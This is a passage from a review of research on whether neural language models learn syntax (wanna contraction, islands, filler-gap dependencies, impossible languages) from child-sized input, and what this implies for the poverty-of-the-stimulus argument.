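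Yang and colleagues also found that models trained on text resembling a child's input did better than models trained on Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues, who had compared only speech to children with Wikipedia, did not find this advantage. It comes mainly from *wanna*, on which the Transformer trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 26%. Averaged over the other eight types, models trained on either text scored 60% at 10 million words, and those trained on Wikipedia did better at 30 and 50 million. On question formation, the models trained on Wikipedia did better at every size.

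### *Wanna* in a second test

A different test of *wanna* supports a more cautious conclusion. *Do BabyLMs Wanna Learn Wanna Contraction?* (Noh and Song, 2026) used sentences built from CHILDES to compare grammatical questions, in which the question word is an object, with ungrammatical ones, in which it is a subject. The study tested 24 models from the 2024 BabyLM Challenge and four standard models, including BERT and GPT-2.

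The standard models were nearly perfect. The BabyLM models showed a modest preference for the grammatical questions. This preference was clearer in models trained on more text and in questions with a common verb after *wanna*. Only encoder-based models, which like BERT use the context on both sides of a word, captured the restriction.

GPT-2 scored only 44% on the *wanna* pairs in PoSH-Bench, so the two tests must measure different things. In PoSH-Bench, the sentences in a pair begin with different question words, and the score depends partly on how common those openings are in the training text. A model could also reject *Who does Anna wanna sleep?* without knowing anything about contraction, because *who* usually stands for a missing object and *sleep* does not take one.

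The claim about children is also in doubt. *Acquiring wanna* (Getz, 2019) reports two experiments in which children did not use *wanna* as adults do, and their error rates depended on how common the following verb was. If children learn the restriction gradually, verb by verb, it is weaker evidence for an innate principle. A model whose success depends on verb frequency would also resemble children in that respect.

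### Comparing models with children

Yang and colleagues used children's scores from earlier studies to estimate how far the models lag behind children. In the table, ages are in years and months, and the models are Transformers.

| Case | Younger children | Older children | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3;2 to 4;7) | 80% (4;7 to 5;11) | 56% | 52% |
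| Binding | 57.5% (4;0 to 4;6) | 89.4% (6;0 to 6;6) | 53% | 73% |
| Islands: phrases like *before visiting* | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 74% | 94% |
| Islands: relative clauses | 55.3% (ages 3 to 4) | 92.5% (ages 4 to 5) | 37% | 65% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models trained on 10 million words match four-year-olds on binding, in that both do better than chance. But they find that models trained on 100 million words score only about 75%, while children approach 90% by age six.

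The tests are too different for the percentages to be compared directly. The children's figures for question formation come from Crain and Nakayama's experiment, in which children had to say a whole question aloud. A child who added an extra *is* was counted as wrong, and chance was far below 50%. In PoSH-Bench, a model only has to choose between the right question and the Move-First version, and none of the children's 168 questions followed Move-First. Even the younger children might have scored close to 100% on the models' test, so the table makes the models look better than they are.

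The children's figures for the other cases come from tasks that required them to produce sentences or act out their meaning. A child who hears the word *himself* in such a task has to work out who it refers to. The model only has to prefer *himself* to *herself*, which it can often do correctly by matching the nearest noun, and it never has to understand the sentence.

### Three added biases

Built-in preferences might help if ordinary networks learn too slowly. Yang and colleagues tried three such preferences on a four-layer Transformer, which they trained for ten passes through the 10 million filtered words.

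The weakest bias came from brackets. The model first trained for 2,000 steps to predict the next symbol in strings such as `([{])}`, in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed by one of the same type. To predict well, it has to remember which brackets are still open, much as a reader has to remember a subject while reading a relative clause. It then trained on English, starting from the resulting weights. The strings contain no words or grammar rules, so they can teach only a general tendency to track distant connections.

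The strongest bias came from parse trees. In a Transformer, attention determines how much each word's representation draws on each earlier word, usually based on the words and their positions. The Tree-Planted Transformer, which Ryo Yoshida and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the distance between each pair of words in the sentence's parse tree. Training pushes attention toward words that are close in the tree, even if far apart in the sentence. A parser supplied the trees, so the model received information that a child would have to work out.

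The last bias was a preference for recent words that faded during training. It follows Elissa Newport's proposal that children learn language well partly because their limited memory makes them concentrate on short stretches. The attention weights for word *i* are

softmax(qᵢKᵀ + rᵗbᵢ)

where qᵢKᵀ contains the ordinary scores for earlier words, and softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one. The list bᵢ contains each word's distance back, as a negative number. The number *t* counts passes through the text, and Yang and colleagues set *r* to 0.6. With *t* = 1, a word ten places back loses 10 × 0.6 = 6 points, which cuts its weight before normalization to about 0.25% of what it would have been. With *t* = 10, it loses only 0.06 points and keeps about 94%.

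On BLiMP, Zorro and another general set of minimal pairs, the model with parse trees did best, followed by the one with the fading preference. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were small. Two versions of the paper also disagree about them:

- In one version, which trained every model on single sentences, the model with parse trees was the worst overall on PoSH-Bench but did well on binding. Bracket pretraining helped with question formation.
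- In the other, which gave longer stretches of text to all but the model with parse trees, that model had a slight lead, mostly because of question formation. Brackets combined with the fading preference helped with islands.

So the same bias can seem to help with a case in one setup but not in another. Yang and colleagues suggest that a learner may need several biases at once, or that these effects depend on how the bias is built into the network. They did not search widely over settings because of the cost.

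### Why brackets can help

The bracket method had looked more promising in a larger experiment. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained Transformers on an artificial language and then on web text. They predicted that the best artificial languages would have nested structure and would also be simple enough for a Transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. They compared four:

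| Language | Example | Nested structure | Easy for a Transformer to extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | `((()))` | yes | yes |
| Many types, properly nested | `([{}])` | yes | no |
| Many types, free to cross | `([{])}` | yes | yes |
| Copying | `123123` | no | no |

The language with crossing brackets worked best and needed only 500 training steps. Properly nested brackets came second. Copying and random strings both made the model worse at predicting English, so not all extra training helps. Beyond a certain point, more training on brackets made the model learn English less well afterward.

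In their largest test, a model with a billion parameters read 1.63 billion word pieces of English. After starting with brackets, it reached the same accuracy in predicting text with a total of 1.10 billion:

1 − 1.10 / 1.63 ≈ 33% less training text

To check whether the nesting itself mattered, Hu and colleagues generated strings that imitated the frequencies of one, two or three neighbouring brackets without obeying the nesting rule. Training on these strings helped less than training on properly nested ones. The attention heads important for the brackets remained important for English. When they kept only these heads, half of the total, the model predicted text and judged grammar better than when they kept a random half.

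This is good evidence that practice with nested structure speeds up learning, but weaker evidence that it gives a model a preference for hierarchical rules. Practice with each of the four artificial languages, including copying, which has no hierarchy, improved accuracy on BLiMP. Accuracy on some types of BLiMP pair fell after bracket training. Hu and colleagues trained even their smaller models on about 665 million word pieces of English, several times what a child hears by puberty, so they did not test the method where text is scarce. Yang and colleagues found no consistent gain on PoSH-Bench at 10 million words.

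### Starting weights learned from artificial languages

Brackets give a network one habit chosen by hand. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a whole system of preferences. They published the work in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their method has these steps:

1. Define a probability distribution over artificial languages that makes languages with short definitions more likely. For example, one definition is "one or more copies of AB", which gives AB, ABAB and so on.
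2. Draw a language from the distribution, make a copy of the network, and train the copy on a few strings.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language, then adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.
4. Repeat with new languages, 25,000 times in all.

The resulting LSTM should learn simple artificial languages quickly. On 56 languages it had not seen, it did almost as well as a symbolic learner with an explicit preference for simple definitions. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples.

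The gains on English were much smaller. McCoy and Griffiths used the same 8.5 million words of speech to children as Yedetore's team, and the new starting weights lowered perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67. The advantage was larger with less text. A small network trained on one thirty-second of the corpus reached a perplexity of 51.2 with the new weights, compared with 57.4 without them.

Accuracy also rose slightly on four sets of minimal pairs, and in two of them most of the gain came from pairs testing recursion, such as *The book on the chair in the room is blue* against *The book was on the chair in the room is blue*. Without the recursion pairs, the two scores in one set were nearly equal, at 73.3% and 73.2%. The artificial languages contained repetition of this kind, so the network probably benefited where English resembled them. A clearer effect was that the network predicted a sentence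 would be repeated after it appeared once, as often happens in speech to children.

McCoy and Griffiths present the method as a tool for giving networks different candidate biases and finding out which produce the most humanlike learning. They do not claim that people get their biases this way. The tool would be very useful in the debate over innate grammar, provided that it transfers the bias the researcher chose.

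Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) dispute this in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, concluding that the network acquires ready-made mechanisms, not a preference for simplicity. They found that practice on one artificial language could help as much as practice on 5,000, as long as that language required a useful mechanism such as counting. Complex languages worked as well as simple ones. The benefit disappeared with GRUs, which are poor at counting.

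Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in a *Comment* on the paper, add that the method changes only where learning starts. Nothing in the later training rewards simple solutions, so the network can drift away from them. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it began to overfit, fitting its training strings better and new strings worse.

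They also tested it on strings of A's followed by the same number of B's. After 1,000 examples, it scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 A's, whereas the symbolic learner had found the rule for any number. A second comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, concludes that the simulations do not show rapid learning in English either.

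## The dispute over island constraints on questions

Before Yang and colleagues included islands in PoSH-Bench, two groups had drawn opposite conclusions about them, partly from the same networks. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, concluded that networks with no built-in grammar learn islands from text. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that such networks fail on closely related sentences, and that this failure may support Chomsky's argument.

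### Fillers, gaps and islands

In *I know what the lion devoured yesterday*, the verb *devoured* needs an object, but none follows it. The question word *what* fills that role from the front of the clause. Linguists call *what* the filler and the empty position after the verb the gap. Each needs the other, as these four sentences show (an asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence, and a line marks the gap):

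```
Filler and gap:        I know what the lion devoured __ yesterday
Gap, no filler:      * I know that the lion devoured __ yesterday
Filler, no gap:      * I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday
Neither:               I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday
```

A question word and its gap can be far apart, as in *I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour __ last night*. English speakers reject *I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured __ last night*, even though the sentence is shorter, because its gap is inside a relative clause. A relative clause is one of the islands in PoSH-Bench. The linguist John Robert Ross named islands in 1967, and English has about a dozen kinds.

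Island constraints look harder to learn than the rule for yes/no questions, because no sentence a child hears contradicts a rule that allows gaps everywhere. A child might notice that gaps never occur inside relative clauses, but this is weak evidence that such gaps are ungrammatical, since children never hear most grammatical sentences either. Yet in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), which introduced PoSH-Bench, Yang and colleagues note that children are sensitive to some islands by the age of three.

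Similar islands also turn up in unrelated languages. Nativists explain both facts by proposing that children never consider a grammar that allows gaps in these places. Other linguists doubt that islands are rules of grammar. They attribute the effect to the difficulty of processing the sentences or to how speakers organize information in conversation.

In 2013, Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse built a computer model that learned islands from sentences whose phrases were already marked. The model listed the phrases containing each gap, from the top of the sentence down, and estimated from speech to children how common each run of three phrases was. It gave low scores to gaps reached through rare runs, which broadly matched people's judgements. Like the tree networks of McCoy and colleagues, it left open how a learner finds the phrases. Wilcox and colleagues later used networks that receive only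 text.

### Measuring the link between filler and gap

Rare words can mislead a comparison of whole sentences: one of the networks that Wilcox and colleagues tested gave *Snails died the old* a higher probability than *The ancient crustaceans expired*. They therefore compared the same words in different contexts. Their measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

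S(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. People take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

The experiment crosses two factors, whether a sentence has a filler and whether it has a gap, which gives the four lion sentences above. The table works through one set with invented probabilities. *Yesterday* comes after *devoured* if there is a gap, and *the gazelle* does if there is none.

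| | After *what* (filler) | After *that* (no filler) | Effect of the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: *yesterday* | 1/32, or 5 bits | 1/512, or 9 bits | 5 − 9 = −4 bits |
| No gap: *the gazelle* | 1/256, or 8 bits | 1/64, or 6 bits | 8 − 6 = +2 bits |

The filler makes the gap 16 times more probable and the ordinary object 4 times less probable. The difference between the two effects measures how strongly the network links fillers with gaps:

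[S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)] = 2 − (−4) = 6 bits

A network that ignored fillers would score 0. Inside an island, a filler should make little difference to what comes next, so both effects should shrink towards zero. If they fell to −1 and +0.5 bits, the score would be 1.5 bits, and the island would have reduced it by 4.5 bits. Wilcox and colleagues used a regression over many sets of sentences to test whether such reductions were larger than expected by chance.

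### Four networks and seven islands

They tested two LSTMs and two Transformers, with a 5-gram model as a baseline. The last column gives the size of the training text in years of listening at 11 million words a year, the top of Hart and Risley's range.

| Network | Training text | Amount | Listening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia LSTM | Wikipedia | 90 million words | 8 years |
| News LSTM | news reports | about 1 billion words | 80 years |
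| GPT-2 | web pages | about 8 billion word pieces | about 10 lifetimes |
| GPT-3 | mostly web pages | about 114 billion words | over 100 lifetimes |

A network could pass the basic test with the linear rule "after a filler, expect a gap somewhere later". To rule this out, Wilcox and colleagues tested sentences like *The fact that Anna knows who the boy thanked the nurse surprised __ yesterday*. This sentence is ungrammatical because the gap comes after *who* but lies outside the clause that *who* introduces. Compared with sentences whose gap was inside the clause, the filler's effect shrank or reversed in all four networks but did not change in the 5-gram model. Distance alone does not explain this, because fillers still had an effect on gaps up to five clauses down, although the effect weakened with depth. Of about 100,000 sentences in a parsed portion of CHILDES, only nine have four layers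 of embedded clauses.

The main experiment covered seven islands:

| Island | Ungrammatical example | Networks that showed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct clause | *I know what the patron got mad after the librarian lost __ yesterday* | all four |
| Clause inside a noun phrase | *I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted __ yesterday* | all four |
| Coordination | *I know what the man bought the painting and __ at the antique shop* | all four |
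| Embedded question | *I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted __ yesterday* | all four |
| Left branch of a noun phrase | *I know how expensive you bought __ car last week* | all but GPT-2 |
| Subject | *I know who the painting by __ fetched a high price* | all but the Wikipedia LSTM |
| Clause as subject | *I know who for the seniors to defeat __ will be trivial* | news LSTM and GPT-3 |

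The effect was significant in 24 of the 28 combinations of network and island. Wilcox and colleagues tested whether the networks lose track of earlier words inside complicated phrases. They used sentences such as *The baron said whether they brushed his hair*, in which *baron* should make *his* more probable than *her*. That preference was as strong inside islands as outside them, so the networks could still use earlier words there. The control covered every island except the left-branch island.

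Wilcox and colleagues concluded that their results refute the poverty of the stimulus argument for islands. As they state it, the argument assumes that no general-purpose learning method favours the correct rules over the alternatives, and they offered the networks as a counterexample. They added that nativists can still appeal to the similarity of islands across languages.

Islands also differ between languages. Norwegian speakers accept some gaps inside phrases that are islands in English, so children have to learn which phrases are islands in their language. In *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian* (2023), Anastasia Kobzeva and colleagues reported that networks can learn this pattern too. This is further evidence that networks don't merely lose track of fillers in complicated phrases, since that would give them English-like islands in every language.

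Wilcox and colleagues' conclusion is strongest for the four islands that all the networks learned, because one of those networks, the Wikipedia LSTM, had read about as much as an older child has heard. The Wikipedia LSTM missed two of the other three islands. Results near the threshold also depend on the test sentences. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), Wilcox, Futrell, Levy and Takashi Morita tested the same two LSTMs with an earlier set of sentences. The Wikipedia LSTM failed on embedded questions, the news LSTM failed on noun phrases containing a clause that begins with *that*, and both failed on subjects. By 2021, with more test items, only the Wikipedia LSTM's failure on subjects remained.

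### When a second gap rescues the first

People know more about islands than where gaps cannot go. In some sentences, a gap inside an island becomes acceptable if there is another gap elsewhere. Lan and colleagues tested two constructions of this kind:

```
Parasitic gap
 * I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon
   I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon

Across-the-board movement
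 * I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy you soon
   I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon
```

In the first pair, *John's talking to* is the subject, and subjects are islands. The gap inside it is acceptable only because there is another gap after *annoy*, so linguists call it parasitic. In the second pair, each half of the coordination is an island unless both halves contain a gap, in which case *who* fills both gaps "across the board". A learner who had memorized "no gaps inside subjects" would wrongly reject the good sentence with the parasitic gap.

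Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. They tested three of the networks that Wilcox and colleagues had used, leaving out the news LSTM because it was too slow. They added GPT-j (a Transformer trained on about 400 billion word pieces), a Transformer trained on Wikipedia, and two of the networks that Yedetore and colleagues had trained on CHILDES.

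Their first measure is whether, after *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy*, the network gives the grammatical *soon* a higher probability than the ungrammatical *you*. GPT-3 did so in 40.9% of the sets with parasitic gaps and 71.6% of the others. The remaining six networks scored at most 18.1% and 30.1%, so they usually ranked *you* higher.

This measure is harsh in one way, because it compares different words and *you* is much more common than *soon*. Also, a network that gives *you* a high probability has not yet made a mistake, because a gap could still follow, as in *I know who John met recently and is going to bother you about*. Wilcox and colleagues had noted the same limit in their own design, where a filled object position is an error only if no gap appears by the end of the sentence.

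The second measure addresses most of this. It compares the network's preference for *soon* over *you* after a prefix with a filler with its preference after a prefix without one, *I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy*. The network succeeds if the filler strengthens its preference for a gap at all, which means a score above 0 in the worked calculation. GPT-3 and GPT-j did well on this measure, but GPT-2 stayed below 80% and the smaller networks scored much lower. The Wikipedia Transformer succeeded in 56.7% of the sets for across-the-board movement and only 14.4% of those for parasitic gaps.

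A score of 14.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the filler must have made this network assign a lower probability to a gap after *annoy*. The network may have learned to pair each filler with a single gap, so that the gap after *talking to* made another one less likely in its predictions. That would be a reasonable generalization from ordinary questions, but it is not the rule of English.

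### Retraining with the missing sentences

Even so, the networks might have failed because of their own limits. Lan and colleagues therefore retrained the Wikipedia Transformer after adding 200 generated sentences to its training text, such as *I know who John's praising of amused lately*. The test sentences were more complex, with phrases such as *is about to* or *is likely to* before the final verb. The table gives the share of test sets in which the network succeeded.

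| Construction | Measure | Original text | Enriched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | prefers the gap outright | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps | filler strengthens the preference for a gap | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board movement | prefers the gap outright | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board movement | filler strengthens the preference for a gap | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues argue that the network can improve, so its earlier failure reflects a lack of evidence in the text as well as its own weaknesses. Wikipedia contains about as many words as a child hears in eight years. If that is too little for a learner without relevant biases, and people learn the pattern anyway, then people must have such biases. Lan and colleagues use the networks as stand-ins for better general-purpose learners of the future, not for children. They also regard the failures as evidence that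 current networks are poor theories of human language, a case Katzir has made more broadly in other work.

The argument would establish an innate bias but not linguistic nativism, because Lan and colleagues set aside whether the bias is specific to language. They call this part of their case tentative, since the original text may contain other kinds of evidence that their network could not use. They retrained the network with only one random seed. The added sentences also closely resemble the test sentences, even sharing the opening *I know who John*, so some of the gain may come from learning that opening.

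Wilcox and colleagues could answer in several ways. They had claimed success for the basic link between fillers and gaps and for particular islands, and the new results do not overturn those findings. They had also written that a network's failure does not show that a structure is unlearnable. A failure may come from a poor choice of learner, whereas a single success can refute the claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire something. The retraining result can even support their side, because the extra sentences made up less than 0.02% of the text, so a network can learn something about the two constructions even when they are rare. Counting could then show whether children hear enough of them, as with yes/no questions.

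The choice of test sentences matters here too. In a draft under the same title, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022) had used simpler sentences such as *I know who Mary's talking to insulted yesterday*. On the second measure, GPT-3 scored 98% on parasitic gaps and the other networks scored between 69% and 88%. All of them scored at least 90% on across-the-board movement. Lan, Chemla and Katzir still counted this as failure, because the networks made errors on simple sentences that people judge easily. These scores weaken any claim that networks know nothing about these constructions, but someone who knows the rule should also be able to apply it when *is going to* comes before the verb.

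None of this supports the broader claim that the input is enough to learn the whole system of fillers and gaps. GPT-3 and GPT-J come closest to learning it, but they were trained on the equivalent of more than 100 lifetimes of speech.

### One generalization or one for each construction

Fillers and gaps also appear in constructions other than questions, such as clefts (*It is these snacks that Mary bought*), topicalization (*These snacks, Mary bought*) and *tough*-movement (*These snacks are tough to buy*). All of these constructions obey the same island constraints, so many linguists assume a single underlying rule. A learner with such a rule could use common questions to learn about rare clefts, rather than needing enough examples of each.

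Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Wikipedia LSTM in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*. They retrained it after adding 864 grammatical clefts to its training data, half with a gap and half without, and later did the same with topicalization. The table gives the interaction between filler and gap in sentences without islands. Their regression reverses the sign of the score calculated above, so a clearly negative number means the network links fillers with gaps.

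| Construction tested | Original text | With added clefts | With added topicalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Clefts | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
| *Tough*-movement | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalization | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.12 (not significant) |

Extra clefts did not help the network learn topicalization, the one construction it had not already learned. Even topicalized sentences taught it only to expect a gap after a filler, not to expect an object when there was no filler. The added clefts improved its treatment of islands in clefts but worsened it in *tough*-movement. Howitt and colleagues concluded that the network learns each construction separately. The test is weak for three of the four constructions, because the network already linked fillers to gaps in them and had little to gain.

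Howitt and colleagues also found a problem with the measure that Wilcox and colleagues used. The overall interaction suggested that the original network respected islands in clefts, but when Howitt and colleagues separated sentences with a gap from those without, only the sentences with a gap fitted that reading. In the sentences without a gap, the network rated the grammatical continuation as less likely than the ungrammatical one. The measure hid this by adding the two effects together. Wilcox and colleagues did plot the two effects separately for their questions, but their significance tests relied on the combined score.

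Evidence from inside larger models favours a shared generalization. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (2025) uses *distributed interchange interventions*, which replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another sentence to see whether the prediction changes accordingly. The results indicate that language models analyse questions, relative clauses and similar constructions in much the same abstract way, though frequency and the type of filler also matter. The two findings are compatible, since a model may develop a shared mechanism after training on a great deal of text without having used it to learn one construction from another.

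Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, looked for such transfer in models trained on speech to children. They first wrote a program to find fillers and gaps in 57 English CHILDES collections, which contain about 2.8 million utterances. Main-clause questions such as *Who did the professor praise?* were roughly ten times as common as embedded questions or relative clauses. If learners apply what they learn from one construction to others, these frequent questions could give them a lot of indirect evidence about the rarer constructions.

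Zhou and colleagues then trained models on about 2 million words and word pieces from CHILDES, each time removing one of the three constructions. Performance fell more on the removed construction than on the others, which again suggests learning construction by construction. But that amount of text is no more than the lowest estimate of what a child hears in a year, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

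### Islands with a child's amount of text

The networks in the original dispute were trained mostly on text meant for adults. In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on the 10-million-word and 100-million-word BabyLM collections and tested them using the design of Wilcox and colleagues, with 20 sets of sentences for each construction. The 10-million-word model showed no significant link between fillers and gaps in any construction, although it showed half of the expected pattern in several. The 100-million-word model linked fillers with object gaps and respected embedded-question islands when Chang and colleagues measured surprisal over the whole embedded clause. It did not respect adjunct islands. On the same measure, neither of two entries from the 2024 BabyLM competition respected any island.

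These results are less favourable than those of the Wikipedia LSTM, which learned both islands from slightly less text. They also look worse than the results in PoSH-Bench, where the Transformer trained on 100 million words got 94% of the pairs with adjunct islands right. But a minimal pair requires only one correct comparison, whereas Chang and colleagues required the right effect both with and without a gap. Their small test sets also make a real effect easier to miss. Longer training did not help consistently. After 15 passes through the text, the 100-million-word model had lost some of what it had learned, and after 20 it had recovered only part of that loss, so it showed no clear sign of the structural grokking that Murty and colleagues had seen.

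Chang and colleagues also retrained their models after adding 100 sentences containing adjunct clauses, none with a filler or gap. The 100-million-word model improved on one of their tests but still did not fully learn the island, which they took as support for the view that people have innate biases that models lack. The experiment is too weak for that conclusion. The original collections already contained 4,145 and 20,115 adjunct clauses, so the additions raised those counts by only about 2% and 0.5%. An adjunct clause without a filler also gives no direct information about whether a filler can reach into one.

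## Whether models can also learn impossible languages

The dispute over islands is about whether networks can learn what children learn. On the nativist view, an innate language faculty leads children to the right grammar, so it should also prevent them from learning some systems. Chomsky drew this conclusion in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), giving examples of operations that are easy to state but that no human grammar should use, such as reversing the order of a string of words or swapping every odd-numbered word with the word after it.

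Warstadt and Bowman, who found that BERT preferred hierarchical rules in some tasks, accepted learning impossible languages as a fair test, saying that a network with a human-like bias should struggle with some linear rules. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed in the *New York Times* that programs such as ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They relied on a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, whose recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

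The claim matters because a network that could learn any pattern would learn English too, so its success with English would not be evidence of a human-like bias. But a network that has difficulty learning an unnatural language need not have a human-like bias either. Scrambling a sentence breaks up its phrases and also separates words from the neighbours that help to predict them. A 5-gram model, which does not represent phrases, would also do worse on scrambled English.

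### English altered by rule

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran the first large test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered every sentence of the 100-million-word BabyLM text by a fixed procedure and trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the result. The table shows what the main procedures do to *He cleans his very messy bookshelf*. It uses whole words for clarity, though most of the procedures operate on word pieces.

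| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | *very He bookshelf cleans messy his* |
| Fixed shuffle, the same for all sentences of one length | *cleans bookshelf He messy his very* |
| Shuffle within windows of three words | *his He cleans bookshelf very messy* |
| Even-numbered positions first, then odd (counting from zero) | *He his messy cleans very bookshelf* |
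| Full reversal | *bookshelf messy very* R *his cleans He* |
| Reversal after a marker | *He cleans his* R *bookshelf messy very* |
| Verb ending moved four words to the right | *He clean his very messy bookshelf* S |

The marker R appears at a random place in each sentence, including in the control language for the reversals. S replaces the ending of a singular verb, and P replaces that of a plural one. In the control for the counting rule, S or P comes directly after the verb, as in *He clean* S *his very messy bookshelf*. Another version of the counting rule counts four word pieces instead of four words.

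Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each language and measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by fixed shuffles and then shuffles within windows, which were easier when the windows were smaller. Perplexity for the reversals and counting rules was close to that of their controls, but the control was always lowest.

Kallini and colleagues published these perplexities only as curves. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, give figures for GPT-2 on the 10-million-word version of the text:

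| Procedure | Control | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 23.2 | 42.7 |
| Fixed shuffle by length | 23.2 | 36.8 |
| Even positions, then odd | 23.2 | 30.3 |
| Reversal after a marker | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| Full reversal | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 24.3 | 32.1 |
| Marker four word pieces after the verb | 24.3 | 26.2 |

The ranking is similar, although the rule that counts words looks much harder here than in the original study.

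Random shuffling would be harder for any learner. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so choosing one at random adds log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, of unpredictability to the sentence. English grammar and meaning leave far fewer likely orders. The other procedures are reversible, so a perfect learner would predict the altered sentences exactly as well as the originals. A gap in perplexity is therefore evidence about the learner only for the languages these procedures produce.

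Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the marker, S or P, where the rule puts it, and how much more surprising the next word was if the marker was missing. On both measures, the models learned the control rule best. They also learned to expect the markers in the right place under the counting rules, and did better when the rule counted word pieces, the units GPT-2 reads.

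They then copied part of a model's internal state from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular subject, to see whether the model would switch from S to P. All the models passed the subject's number along in much the same way, but the control model was nearly perfect after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. GPT-2 could therefore learn the counting rules, but more slowly than the control's rule.

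Kallini and colleagues attributed the models' preference to information locality, the tendency in natural language for words that predict each other to be close together. They argued that a model trained to predict the next word favours languages with this property. This bias favours natural language but not hierarchy itself.

Bowers and Mitchell argued in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the difficult ones were random or more complex. A fixed shuffle uses a different order for each sentence length, so the model has to learn many languages at once. Futrell and Mahowald replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every impossible version was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the results, because English was consistently easier,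 but only slightly so for reversals and counting rules.

There is also no agreed list of impossible languages. Kallini and colleagues acknowledged this and chose cases they thought nobody would dispute. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues' ordering from less to more impossible is arbitrary, since no theory specifies how much worse one violation is than another.

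### Counting words against counting nothing

Tim Hunter, a linguist at UCLA, raised a more basic objection in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. Linguists have observed that languages connect distant words through phrases, never by counting the words between them. Testing this difference requires comparing a counting rule with a phrase-based rule that also connects distant words. In the experiment, the counting rule puts the marker four words from the verb, but the control puts it next to the verb. A model can therefore learn the control without phrases, by following the rule "put the marker after the verb".

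The two languages are identical except that the counting language has one more rule to learn. Both keep the ordinary English rules for questions and agreement, so they contain the same amount of hierarchical grammar.

Hunter proposed a fairer control in which the marker moves to the end of the phrase that follows the verb, usually its object:

| Four words after the verb | After the phrase that follows the verb |
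|---|---|
| *He clean the bookshelf with glee* S | *He clean the bookshelf* S *with glee* |
| *He clean it with a big* S *red broom* | *He clean it* S *with a big red broom* |
| *He clean the bookshelf that is* S *messy* | *He clean the bookshelf that is messy* S |

In both columns the marker is separated from the verb, but the distance varies only under the phrase-based rule. A learner with a human-like bias should find the right-hand column easier, even though its marker's position varies more. Building such a language is difficult because a program must find the right phrase in millions of sentences, and linguists disagree about some of the phrases. Hunter also suggested keeping the ordinary control and counting four words from where an auxiliary would stand, a position that is easier to find.

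In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) took up the proposal but left for future work the question of which kinds of language model would show the asymmetry. The experiments with ambiguous data come closer to testing the proposal, and many of the networks in them learned the linear rule.

### Beyond English

Two groups extended the method to other languages and reached different conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, assembled translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, about 10 million words in the English version. They trained GPT-2 three times on each language and three times on each of nine altered versions of it. Seven of the alterations were shuffles from Kallini and colleagues. The others were Chomsky's two examples, full reversal and swapping neighbouring words.

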